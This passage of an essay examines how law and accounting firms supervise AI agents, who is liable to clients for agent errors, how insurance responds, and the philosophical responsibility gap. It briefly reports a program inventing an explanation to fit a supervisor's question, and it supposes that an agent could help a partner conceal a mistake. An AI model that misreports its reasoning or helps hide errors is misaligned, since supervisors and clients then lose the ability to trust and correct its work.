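The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these rules to generative AI. Under the opinion, managers should set clear policies and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that staff follow them. How much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion mainly concerns people who ask a tool for something and then use the answer, so it offers little guidance on supervising an agent that takes, for example, 40 steps overnight.

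Auditors have more detailed rules on supervision. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team. Its standard AS 1201 requires reviewers to evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, and whether the results support the conclusions. The right amount of supervision depends partly on each team member's knowledge and skill, which are hard to judge for an agent. In KPMG's pilot audit, the agents looked better than the firm's accountants in some areas, but people still had to intervene.

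The Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s British standard, ISA (UK) 220, makes the engagement partner responsible for directing and supervising the team and for reviewing its work. Its explanatory material mentions automation bias as a threat to auditors' judgement, a warning that applies to an audit partner who accepts an agent's output because the software is usually right.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the law and FINRA's rules. This requirement applies whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm that uses AI to write to customers still has to supervise those messages.

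Under the senior managers regime of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), named executives are each responsible for particular areas of the business rather than for individual pieces of work. When the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can act against the responsible executive if it shows that he or she did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

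This regime suits agents well because nobody has to compare the agent to an employee. If an agent sends unsuitable investment advice to 500 customers, the regulator can ask who ran that part of the business and what they did to prevent it. Under the same regime, firms have had to certify that the people who approve trading algorithms for use are fit to do so. A professional firm could likewise let only named, tested people approve a new agent or a change to its instructions.

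| Who the rules cover | Who answers | What checking they require | Possible sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solicitors in England and Wales (SRA) | The supervising solicitor, the firm and its managers | Effective supervision, depending on risk; a check of every case cited in court | Fines, suspension or striking off; courts can add costs orders or contempt proceedings |
| Barristers in England and Wales (BSB) | The individual barrister | Independent verification of AI output before using it | Fines, suspension or disbarment; the same court powers |
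| American lawyers (state rules based on the ABA's) | Managing and supervising lawyers, and each lawyer for her own work | Reasonable efforts, with verification that suits the tool and the task | Reprimand, suspension or disbarment; court sanctions |
| UK auditors (FRC) | The engagement partner and the firm | Direction, supervision and review of the team's work | Reprimands, fines or exclusion from audit work |
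| Auditors of US public companies (PCAOB) | The engagement partner and the firm | Review of whether the work was done and supports the conclusions | Censure, fines, bars or loss of registration |
| US securities brokers (FINRA) | The firm and its designated supervisors | A system reasonably designed to achieve compliance | Fines, suspension, bars or expulsion |
| UK financial firms (FCA) | The firm and the responsible senior manager | Reasonable steps to prevent a breach | Fines, public censure or a ban from the industry |

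In every row, a human or a firm is accountable. Most of the rules also leave how much to check to judgement, so a firm won't find a fixed number of memos to review.

### How far an agent resembles a junior

According to the New Law Journal's *Bias in AI*, Paul Philip said while chief executive of the SRA that solicitors should oversee AI just as they supervise a more junior employee. This is sound as advice to check the work, but supervising a junior works partly because of things that are true of juniors, several of which are false or doubtful for an agent.

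Supervisors usually know how their juniors were trained. A newly qualified solicitor has passed exams and worked under supervision, and rule 3.6 makes her manager responsible for keeping her competent. A firm sees little of how a developer trained an AI agent. The BSB expects barristers to understand how a tool was trained, including the limits on its data and the countries and dates it covers. A firm can partly make up for what it doesn't know by testing the agent on old matters where the firm already has the right answers.

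The firm also has to repeat the tests. The SRA says that a trainee needs more checking than someone with a long record of doing similar work well, so supervisors normally check less as a junior improves. But an agent's good record is much weaker evidence once the vendor replaces its model, because a different model did the earlier work. A firm that has cut its checks from every memo to one in ten should probably go back to checking every memo after a major update, at least for a while.

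Juniors have their own professional duties. A junior solicitor must not mislead a court, whatever the partner wants, and can refuse to send a false letter and report a colleague who sends one. An agent may refuse some instructions because of how its developer trained it, but it owes nobody a duty, and someone at the firm can often change its instructions. A partner who wants to hide a mistake might therefore get help more easily from an agent than from a principled trainee.

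In practice, a duty gives less protection than this suggests. In Cork v Smith, the program recommended that the firm admit the error to the court, though it had no professional duties. The junior, who did have them, did not pass that advice on. Duties matter most when the person who owes them knows them and is confident enough to act on them against a senior colleague. A firm can't count on either in its newest staff, so giving their work to a program does lose some protection, but less than it seems.

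Regulators can discipline juniors, which gives juniors a reason to be careful and lets the profession remove someone who is dangerous to clients. Nobody can fine an agent, and it has no career to protect. A firm can stop using it, but this doesn't protect the clients of other firms that use the same model unless the firm tells the vendor or the regulator. Replacing the junior with an agent also leaves fewer people to discipline, and the junior's share of the responsibility falls on the supervisor and the firm, where the judge in Cork v Smith had already put much of it.

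The SRA says that supervision should always include some direct discussion as well as a review of documents. A partner learns a lot from watching a trainee hesitate over a question about notice periods. She can also question an agent, but it may write an explanation to fit the question, as the program did at Pinsent Masons. The nearest substitute is to read the agent's log, ask the agent to point to the clause it relied on, and then read that clause.

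An agent may also know more than its supervisor about some subjects. The SRA's guidance covers the same problem between people in an invented case study, where a solicitor three years after qualifying has to supervise an unauthorised colleague with 20 years' experience. The SRA thinks this can work if the roles are clear and the controls are good, but the solicitor can't hand responsibility to her colleague and has to know enough to understand the work. By the same reasoning, an insolvency lawyer could supervise an agent that knows more insolvency cases than she does, but shouldn't let it write tax advice that she can't follow.

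Finally, the analogy between agents and juniors is weakest in the amount of work each can produce. The rules rarely mention volume because, until recently, it was obvious that a junior's output was limited. A trainee might finish two memos in a day, so one partner could supervise several trainees and still read what they wrote. An agent can finish hundreds of tasks in a day.

### Supervising hundreds of tasks a day

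None of the regulators has set a limit on how many agent tasks one person may supervise. The SRA's advice on supervising people is the best guide available. The SRA asks firms to consider how many people each supervisor can oversee effectively, given the risk of the work and the supervisor's available time. It warns that if the number is too large, supervision becomes infrequent and relies too much on formal processes.

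The SRA's guidance includes invented examples of firms with inadequate supervision. At Firm H, a solicitor with their own caseload supervises ten paralegals doing high-volume work and reviews it only every few months. The SRA would not consider this effective. At Firm K, junior staff do large amounts of high-risk work, including legal aid cases, and the firm checks only a small sample because nobody has time to see every file. The SRA rejects this too, and says that a firm with this business model should pay for enough supervision to support it.

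A firm with a busy agent is most likely to use Firm K's excuse. It would say that the agent produces more work than anyone could read, so the firm reads only a little of it. On the SRA's reasoning, a large volume of high-risk work is a reason to hire more supervisors or accept less work. Some firms already had this problem with human staff. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) advises firms with many unqualified staff for each solicitor, particularly in areas such as debt collection and high-volume consumer claims, to review how they operate as a priority. A firm that replaces those staff with agents could easily leave each solicitor with even more work to supervise.

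For low-risk, standardised work, the SRA accepts that a supervisor may see only a small sample. The sample has to include work the junior didn't ask the supervisor to look at. For an agent, this means the firm should pick tasks at random and not rely on the ones the agent flags as doubtful.

Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks a day for a law firm. Thirty are high-risk (advice to clients or documents for a court), and the other 270 are routine, such as confirming that a document has arrived. Properly checking each high-risk task takes 20 minutes, or ten hours for all 30. Checking a tenth of the routine tasks, at three minutes each, adds about an hour and 20 minutes. If a solicitor can spend five hours a day on review, the firm needs three solicitors. With only one, it would have to limit the agent to about ten high-risk tasks a day.

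The daily sample of 27 routine tasks can also miss a new fault. If a fault affects 2 per cent of the routine work and the solicitor recognises it whenever she sees it, she has a 42 per cent chance of finding it on any one day and a 93 per cent chance within five days. By the end of the fifth day, about 27 routine tasks will contain the fault. If she catches only 41 per cent of the errors she looks at, as the managers did in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, her chance of finding the fault within five days falls to 67 per cent.

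That is probably acceptable if the fault is a misspelt name in a receipt. If it is a wrong court deadline, the task was not low-risk and should have been grouped with the other 30. The firm's system for sorting tasks is therefore part of its supervision, and someone should check that too. Each day, a solicitor could take a few of the tasks marked as routine and ask whether a mistake in them could have hurt the client.

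The SRA recognises two ways for a solicitor to show that she has directed a matter. She can give clear instructions for each matter, or set up a standard process that sends anything unusual to her. For hundreds of tasks a day, only the second is practical. The process works if the person or agent doing the work can tell when something is unusual, which they can't always do.

In another of the SRA's invented cases, six paralegals at a conveyancing firm used a detailed template to advise people buying leases from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, but the firm kept using the old template, and the paralegals didn't realise they had to read the leases as well. Their supervising partner never sampled the outgoing advice and didn't investigate the first complaints. Nobody noticed the problem for more than five years, and the disciplinary tribunal fined the firm £15,000.

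An agent that follows an outdated instruction could do the same damage in a week. The paralegals had no reason to escalate, because each lease looked normal to them. A firm using an agent should therefore set some escalation triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement. For example, the software could send a lease to a solicitor whenever its wording differs from the version the firm based its template on, even if the agent classes the difference as unimportant.

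A second AI model could do some of this checking, but a solicitor would still need to be involved. At Firm A, another of the SRA's examples, three legal executives oversee five paralegals and report exceptions to a solicitor, who also writes the standard documents, meets the legal executives every week and personally decides whether a medical expert's report supports the client's claim. The SRA also wants humans to review AI output. A firm can reasonably use a second model to sort work or find errors, but it still has to decide which judgements a solicitor must make herself.

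The usual legal test is whether supervision is reasonable, and what counts as reasonable changes as a supervisor learns more. Australian solicitors must exercise "reasonable supervision", which their conduct rules don't define. The Queensland Law Society's *Supervision of legal services* explains that a lapse may amount to misconduct if the lawyer knew, or should have known, of something suggesting that closer supervision was needed. With an AI agent, that warning sign could be a client's complaint, an error in the daily sample or a notice that the vendor has changed the model.

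The log makes this test stricter for agents than for juniors. If a trainee forgets to look for amendments, the only evidence may be her memory. An agent's log might show that it failed to open amendments in 12 matters last month, and a regulator could ask why nobody read the log. A firm can't avoid the question by not keeping a log, because the SRA expects solicitors to be able to justify their decisions and firms to show how they supervise.

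A firm should decide in advance what it will do after each kind of warning and write down its reasons. After one wrong deadline, for example, a solicitor might stop the agent from handling deadlines, check every deadline it set in the past month, and let it resume only after it passes a test. If she doesn't have time for this, the firm has given her more work than she can supervise.

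## Liability to the client and who pays

A regulator can fine a firm or strike off a partner for supervising an agent badly, but neither penalty repays the client. To get its money back, the client has to settle with the firm or sue it. How much it recovers may depend on the engagement letter and the firm's insurance.

Suppose a company asks its accountants whether it can sell a subsidiary without paying tax on the gain. An exemption exists, but only for sellers that have owned the shares for at least 12 months. The firm's AI agent reads the client's papers and the legislation, then drafts advice that lists every condition except this one. A tax manager reviews the draft, misses the omission and sends it. The company sells after owning the shares for 11 months, makes a gain of £400,000 and owes £100,000 in tax, at 25 per cent. It would have avoided the tax by waiting another month.

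The Law Gazette considers subtle errors, such as this omission, a greater risk for most practitioners than the fabrications that make headlines.

### What the client has to prove

The company has two overlapping claims, one for breach of contract and one for negligence. Under the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a firm that sells services to a business promises to use reasonable care and skill, even if the engagement letter doesn't mention it. The letter may add other promises, such as review by a partner. This firm would have broken that promise by leaving the review to a manager. The negligence claim doesn't depend on a contract and has four elements.

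| What the client must show | In the tax claim | What the firm might reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | The firm agreed to advise on the exemption | The engagement letter covered only other taxes |
| Breach | A competent tax adviser would have mentioned the 12 months | The firm took as much care as the profession expects |
| Causation | With correct advice, the company would have waited | The company needed the cash at once |
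| Loss | £100,000 in avoidable tax | Waiting would have cost £15,000 in interest |

The buyer might also have refused to wait. English courts deal with this by valuing the lost chance. If the company would have delayed the sale, and there was a 70 per cent chance that the buyer would have agreed, the damages would be £70,000.

Causation can also depend on how the client describes the breach. Suppose the manager sent the draft without opening it, and the client complains that nobody reviewed it. The firm could reply that a proper review would probably have missed the omission too. The usual legal test is whether the client would have avoided the loss "but for" the breach, which here is the missing review. The client could not show this if the manager's catch rate was the 41 per cent that Wiles and colleagues found among managers.

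The client would do better to base its claim on the advice itself. A competent adviser would have included the condition, and a company that knew about it would have waited. A court would probably prefer this claim, because the client paid for advice and the review was only the firm's way of getting that advice right.

### Why the claim is against the firm

If a trainee had carelessly dropped the condition, the firm would have been vicariously liable, meaning that an employer is legally responsible for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. The client would only have had to prove that the trainee was careless. If an agent did the drafting, the client cannot point to an employee who drafted carelessly.

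The best guide to how English courts may deal with this is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, 2026), a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce, which has government support. It published the final statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement doesn't bind any court, but a judge is likely to take it seriously. The Taskforce points out that English judges have adopted its earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

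The Taskforce concludes that AI has no legal personality, so it can't be liable for anything and nobody can be vicariously liable for it, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. A firm can still be vicariously liable for a person who misuses AI. If the tax manager reviewed the draft carelessly, the client has an ordinary claim based on her mistake. If she was careful, the client has to look for fault in how the firm chose, set up or supervised the agent.

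The statement gives several examples of what that fault could be. According to Legal Futures, professionals may be negligent if they don't investigate an AI system before using it for clients, especially if it is new or from an untested provider. They should make sure someone has tested it enough for the task, and anyone who fails to oversee its outputs "is likely to be found negligent". In the tax claim, the firm might have bought a general research agent and never tried it on tax questions. A colleague might have given it a summary of the legislation instead of the full text, or the firm might have allowed the manager only 15 minutes for a review that needed an hour.

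A client who sees only the finished memo could find any of this hard to prove. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects experts to help by experimenting with the AI's prompts. In the tax claim, an expert could run the same instruction 50 times. If the agent dropped the condition in 15 of them, the client could argue that proper testing would have revealed the problem. But the vendor may have withdrawn the model by trial. A firm that kept its test results from when it did the work could then defend itself much better than one that had tested nothing.

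A client's own carelessness can also reduce the damages it receives. The Taskforce accepts that this partial defence, called contributory negligence, applies to harm from AI. If the company's finance director had ignored an email from its bank questioning the holding period, a court might cut the damages by, say, a fifth. It would be much less likely to do so merely because the director trusted the memo, since the company hired accountants so that it wouldn't have to check the tax rules itself.

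Refusing to use AI doesn't protect a firm from liability either. According to Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce's examples of possible negligence include an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for fraud across a very large number of similar transactions. Professionals are always judged against what competent members of their profession do. In *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) note that AI adoption and resources differ widely within professions, which leaves this standard uncertain for now.

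### California's limit on blaming the AI

In California, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. If the tax claim arose in California, the accountants would count as users and could not argue in their defence that the agent had dropped the condition on its own.

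The law changes less than it seems to. The client still has to prove every element of the claim, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill. The committee mentioned Air Canada's attempt at the argument in the Moffatt case but knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it, so the law mostly prevents a future problem.

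Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI. The final text seems to address this objection by expressly allowing evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault. The accountants could therefore still argue that nobody could have expected this error, or that the vendor was partly to blame.

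### When everyone was careful

The claim is fairly easy because any competent tax adviser should know the 12-month condition. It would be harder if the exemption depended on a little-known transitional provision. Suppose the firm had tested the agent on 200 old tax questions with good results. The manager had spent an hour on the draft and read every section it cited, but she missed the provision because it was in another Act.

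Under a duty of care, the client will probably lose if a court finds all of this reasonable, because the firm took the care it promised. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*, the general position is that, without fault, the loss stays where it falls, which here is on the client. Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that the Law Society has identified harm without evidence of negligence as an area of continuing uncertainty.

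Clients already carried some of this risk before advisers used AI. A careful human adviser can miss an obscure rule without being negligent, and a client who had relied on her would get no compensation.

The client still has two arguments. The first is that the court should ask whether a competent adviser doing the research herself would have found the provision, whereas the firm will ask whether a competent reviewer would have noticed the omission. If the adviser would have found it, the firm used a worse method and is asking the court to judge it by that method. Mills & Reeve's summary supports the client here, since it concludes that AI does not lower the professional standard. On this view, the client loses only if a competent human adviser could also have missed the provision.

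The second argument relies on a non-delegable duty. A hospital, for example, can have someone else treat its patients, but it remains responsible for the treatment being safe. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm it had a duty to prevent, even if its decision to use AI was not negligent. If accountants owed this kind of duty, a client could recover damages without having to show fault in the firm's choice of agent or its review of the agent's work.

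It is unclear whether a court would go that far. Mishcon de Reya's examples are employers and hospitals, which protect people from physical harm. Mills & Reeve's example is an NHS trust that blames the developer for a defect in a diagnostic tool, so someone may still have been at fault. An agent that omits an obscure tax rule once, despite good testing, might not have a defect in that sense.

The client's position is much stronger if the firm promised a result. Hughes-Williams and Brain point out that a contract can require a particular outcome, such as an accuracy threshold. If the engagement letter guaranteed that the sale would be free of tax and tax turns out to be due, the firm has broken its promise, even if it tested carefully.

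| What happened | Claim based on reasonable care | Claim based on a promise that the sale will be tax-free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager sent the draft unread, and it left out the 12-month rule | The client should recover | The client recovers |
| The manager read it carefully but missed the 12-month rule | The client should recover, because a competent adviser knows the rule | The client recovers |
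| The firm chose, tested and reviewed well, and a competent adviser could also have missed the obscure rule | The client probably gets nothing | The client recovers |

An accuracy threshold may not protect a client against a single expensive mistake. A firm that promises to get 99 per cent of 1,000 payroll calculations right can make ten mistakes without breaking its promise. If one of them costs the client £100,000, the client still has to prove a lack of care. The client should ask for a promise about the few answers that matter most to it, although many firms will refuse or charge more.

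### What the engagement letter can change

The engagement letter can also affect how a firm may use an agent. According to Pinsent Masons, some clients accept controlled use of AI in a secure environment, while others prefer to prohibit it. If the company had prohibited AI, the accountants would have broken the contract by using the agent at all. The company would still have to show that the breach caused its loss, for instance by showing that a person would probably have included the condition.

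Most engagement letters will fall between permitting AI and prohibiting it. The Taskforce thinks professionals must be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI they plan to use works. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and solicitors professional indemnity risks* advises solicitors to put their proposed use of AI in their terms of business, so that the client can object or ask for a human check. A general sentence such as "we may use technology to provide our services" gives the client little chance to do either. A clearer one would tell the client that an agent drafts tax advice and that a qualified manager checks it before it goes out.

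Telling a client about an agent doesn't make the client responsible for the agent's mistakes. A firm that wants to shift that risk has to say so in the contract, and the client can then challenge the term in court. A client that wasn't told about the agent isn't entitled to damages for that alone, and would have to show that it would have acted differently had it known.

Firms more commonly limit the risk by capping their liability. If the accountants' letter caps their liability at £75,000, the company will bear £25,000 of its loss even if it wins. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, such a cap generally has to be reasonable. Courts consider, among other things, the firm's resources and whether it could have insured itself. A £75,000 cap in a letter from a firm with £5 million of insurance might therefore be open to challenge, though less so if the client was a large company that negotiated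 the fee and the cap together.

Taxation (2001) describes *Killick v PricewaterhouseCoopers*, in which the executors of a dead shareholder sued accountants over a valuation of his shares. The judge had to consider whether the liability cap in the accountants' terms was reasonable, and whether it could protect them from someone who was not their client. The judge refused to find for the executors without a trial. A firm could face the same question about non-clients if a client company passed an agent's tax memo to a lender who relied on it.

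### What the vendor owes

A firm that pays its client will want some of the money back from the agent's vendor. In the Taskforce's view, liability depends on what each company in the chain supplied. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that it couldn't foresee or that nobody had tested enough. A company that sells a tax agent is therefore more exposed than the developer of the model inside it. A developer is also more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

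In practice, the contract between the firm and the vendor will often decide which of them pays. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of the UK Parliament, argues in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to those who deploy their systems. The committee considered AI in general, but a small accounting firm is in much the same position when a large vendor offers it standard terms. If the firm pays £12,000 a year and the terms cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees, the firm can recover at most £12,000 under the contract, however serious the fault. If English law governs the contract, the firm may be able to challenge the cap as unreasonable.

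The firm could instead claim a contribution from the vendor under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets one party that is liable for a loss recover part of it from another. But the vendor must also be liable to the client for the same damage. The client has no contract with the vendor, and English courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial loss between parties who have never dealt with each other. So a firm should read the vendor's terms before it buys, especially to check whether the vendor promises anything about accuracy.

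Product liability doesn't require fault, but in the UK it wouldn't cover a company's avoidable tax bill. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers of defective products liable only for death, injury and damage to private property. The Taskforce also thinks pure software is unlikely to count as a product, though Whittaker reports that the Law Commission plans to review this.

The European Union has gone further. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the Taskforce's approach with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. But it appears to compensate only individuals, and only for death, injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It therefore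 seems to offer nothing to companies that have only lost money, or to most business clients of law and accounting firms.

### What professional indemnity insurance covers

Professional indemnity insurance, usually called errors and omissions (E&O) cover in the US, protects a firm against claims that its work caused a client loss. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover a claim over negligent advice whether or not AI had helped to write the advice. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes how insurers are now replacing this "silent AI" cover with exclusions, lower limits and special conditions.

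Some exclusions are very broad. The insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls an "absolute" exclusion in several kinds of policy, including E&O. According to Policyholder Pulse, it excludes claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI, which would include the tax claim. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes another policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. Under that wording, a firm could lose its cover even if AI had only corrected the grammar of the advice.

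Other wordings are more specific to agents. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) reports exclusions for claims arising from "autonomous decision-making systems". The accountants might avoid that exclusion by arguing that the manager made the decision and the agent only drafted the memo. That argument would be much weaker if the agent had sent the advice itself. A review point could therefore protect a firm's insurance cover even when the reviewer misses the error.

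Courts read broad exclusions narrowly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal*, and a firm might defeat one that would otherwise remove all of its professional cover. The article gives the example of a malpractice claim linked to AI only because the firm had used AI to create marketing material. The accountants would have a harder case, because the agent made the mistake the client is suing over.

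These examples show what insurers can exclude, but not how many firms have lost cover. Most are American, and some come from lawyers who represent policyholders in disputes with insurers. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading through both general liability and E&O policies. Standard American forms available since January 2026 let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. But that insurance is for things like injury, property damage and defamation, and wouldn't normally pay for bad tax advice anyway.

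English solicitors have more protection than most because the SRA sets minimum terms for their compulsory insurance, which restrict what an insurer can exclude. Solicitors Journal still predicts disputes over the exclusion for cyber losses and over work that AI does without human involvement.

Some insurers have introduced absolute exclusions for AI risks, but others are starting to cover those risks through new products, including endorsements (changes to a policy's standard terms) that restore cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe these changes for the law firm Slaughter and May in discussing a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. The insurer Chubb lists negligent advice among the AI losses that professional indemnity policies may cover. But in the same guide, Chubb advises buyers to check whether an error made by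 AI falls within the policy's definition of "professional services". A firm should get the answer in writing before it lets an agent give advice.

A firm also has to tell its insurer about the agent. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a talk to the Lloyd's Market Association, included questions about AI for insurance application forms. Solicitors Journal advises firms to be candid at renewal and to keep insurers informed as their use of AI changes. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if a firm fails to disclose something important and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer can reduce its payment in proportion, unless the policy waives that right. If the accountants paid a premium of £12,000 and the insurer would have charged £16,000 had it known about the agent, the insurer may pay only three-quarters of the claim.

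### One error, many claims

If an agent drops the same condition for many clients, the insurance policy may treat the resulting claims as one or as many. Insurers call this problem aggregation, and Francis-Pike and colleagues expect it to be difficult to resolve when an AI tool has repeated an error.

Suppose the agent gives 40 clients the same wrong advice, and each loses £100,000. The firm's policy pays up to £2 million for each claim after an excess of £10,000, which is the part the firm pays itself. If the losses count as 40 claims, the firm pays 40 excesses, or £400,000, and the insurer pays the remaining £3.6 million. If they count as one claim, the insurer pays only £2 million, and the firm pays the other £2 million.

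When losses are small, the firm would want the opposite result. If 40 clients each lose £8,000 and the policy treats these as separate claims, the insurer pays nothing, because each claim is below the excess. If they count as one claim for £320,000, the insurer pays £310,000. A firm that uses one agent for many small clients should therefore check both its policy's overall limit and how the policy groups claims.

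### Who bears the £100,000

The table applies these terms to the original tax claim. It assumes that the £75,000 cap in the engagement letter is valid, the policy has a £10,000 excess, and the vendor pays its maximum of £12,000 when it is at fault. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the firm's right to recover money from others, so the table credits the vendor's payment to the insurer when the policy covers the claim.

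| Situation | Client | Firm | Insurer | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm and vendor at fault; the policy covers the claim | £25,000 | £10,000 | £53,000 | £12,000 |
| Firm and vendor at fault; the policy excludes AI | £25,000 | £63,000 | £0 | £12,000 |
| Nobody at fault; the firm promised only care | £100,000 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Nobody at fault; the firm promised a result, and the policy excludes such promises | £25,000 | £75,000 | £0 | £0 |

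Firms are reluctant to promise results because many professional indemnity policies exclude guarantees that go beyond reasonable care (last row). A firm that broke such a guarantee would have to pay from its own money. A small firm might not have enough, and the client's stronger legal claim would then be worth little. A client that wants a guarantee should ask whether the firm's insurer has agreed to cover it.

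### Claims so far

Whittaker notes that very few cases about liability for AI have reached the courts, so little of this has been tested. In September 2026, lawyers who work with insurers wrote in Mondaq's *The Next Wave* that they were "not yet seeing a raft of claims" against professional businesses, but expected more as professionals increasingly rely on AI.

The closest public examples are payments that firms made without a court ruling on a client's claim. Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee, and Pinsent Masons agreed to cover its former clients' extra costs. Solicitors Journal counts 1,868 cases worldwide in which hallucinated content was submitted to courts, but that number doesn't show how many clients lost money or sued.

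The small number of known claims is weak evidence that agents are safe. Firms often settle quietly, and a client can't sue over a mistake it hasn't noticed. The company in the tax example might believe its sale was exempt until the tax authority examined its return, perhaps two years later. English law generally allows six years to bring a claim, and sometimes longer for negligence if the client couldn't have known about the problem earlier. Claims over advice that agents drafted in 2026 could therefore still arrive in 2032.

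## Whether responsibility can be lost, and how a firm answers for a failure

In the tax claim, the advisers had all taken reasonable care, so the client had nobody to recover its loss from. Some philosophers similarly think an AI system can do harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen, so it would be unfair to blame anyone. Even if they are right, the firm may still owe the client an explanation, and somebody at the firm has to give it.

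### The responsibility gap

The argument comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who was writing about lifts, toy robots and Mars vehicles that learn as they operate. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. They have to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do. The operating manual passes control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by using the machine as specified.
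3. A learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the maker, and nobody can inspect everything it has learned.
4. So neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
5. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for it.

In one of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, so nobody could have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

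The supply-contract example seems to have the same structure. When the agent misses the amendment, both the vendor and the partner have an excuse. The vendor built the agent but never saw the client's folder, and the partner knew the folder but didn't know how the agent would search it.

The third step only partly applies to today's agents. A language model usually stays the same between the vendor's updates, so a firm can test it before relying on it. Its behaviour still varies with the files and instructions it gets, and Matthias is right that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned just by inspecting it.

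The fourth step is weaker. Matthias dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run well doesn't guarantee that any particular one will. But a partner doesn't need to know which memo will be wrong. If she sends out 500 memos a year and 2 per cent contain an error, she can expect ten bad ones. She can then decide whether that is acceptable, and people can fairly criticise her decision.

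### Three replies

The first reply is that the firm chose to delegate. Matthias considers having a human expert verify the machine's output and take responsibility for it, but his example is a cancer-detection system for places without experts. He argues that if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. That isn't true of a law firm, where the partner is available but may need only an hour to check a memo that takes five to write. He also argues that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle tasks such as traffic control. But a law firm can do without its agent, since trainees wrote these memos until recently.

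The firm is therefore responsible for taking the risk, but taking it wasn't necessarily wrong. If the firm tested the agent and reviewed its work properly, it may have made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), separates blame from answerability. In his view, a person has to answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

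Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains, as a reason to do the next best thing. A partner who had a duty to give correct advice but gave wrong advice now has to explain the error and correct it. She can do so without understanding how a neural network works internally, because answering for an error is different from giving a technical explanation of it.

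Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, which would excuse the lorry driver. Kiener admits that his own argument isn't conclusive. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of the debate about AI repeats older disputes of this sort. A partner has to answer for the memo on either view, because she used her judgement when she chose the agent and signed the memo.

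The third reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) propose that someone of high standing could agree to be responsible for what autonomous military robots do, even without any other causal link to their actions. Accepting this responsibility would be a condition of holding the office. Law partners already make a similar bargain, in which they get status and a share of the profits and remain accountable for the work they supervise.

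Promising in advance to take responsibility works better for some kinds of responsibility than for others. A partner can promise to explain mistakes and pay for them, but if she was careful, her promise doesn't make it fair to blame her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps and think Matthias described only the first.

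| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in a firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability | Anyone it is fair to blame | The partner and the vendor both have good excuses |
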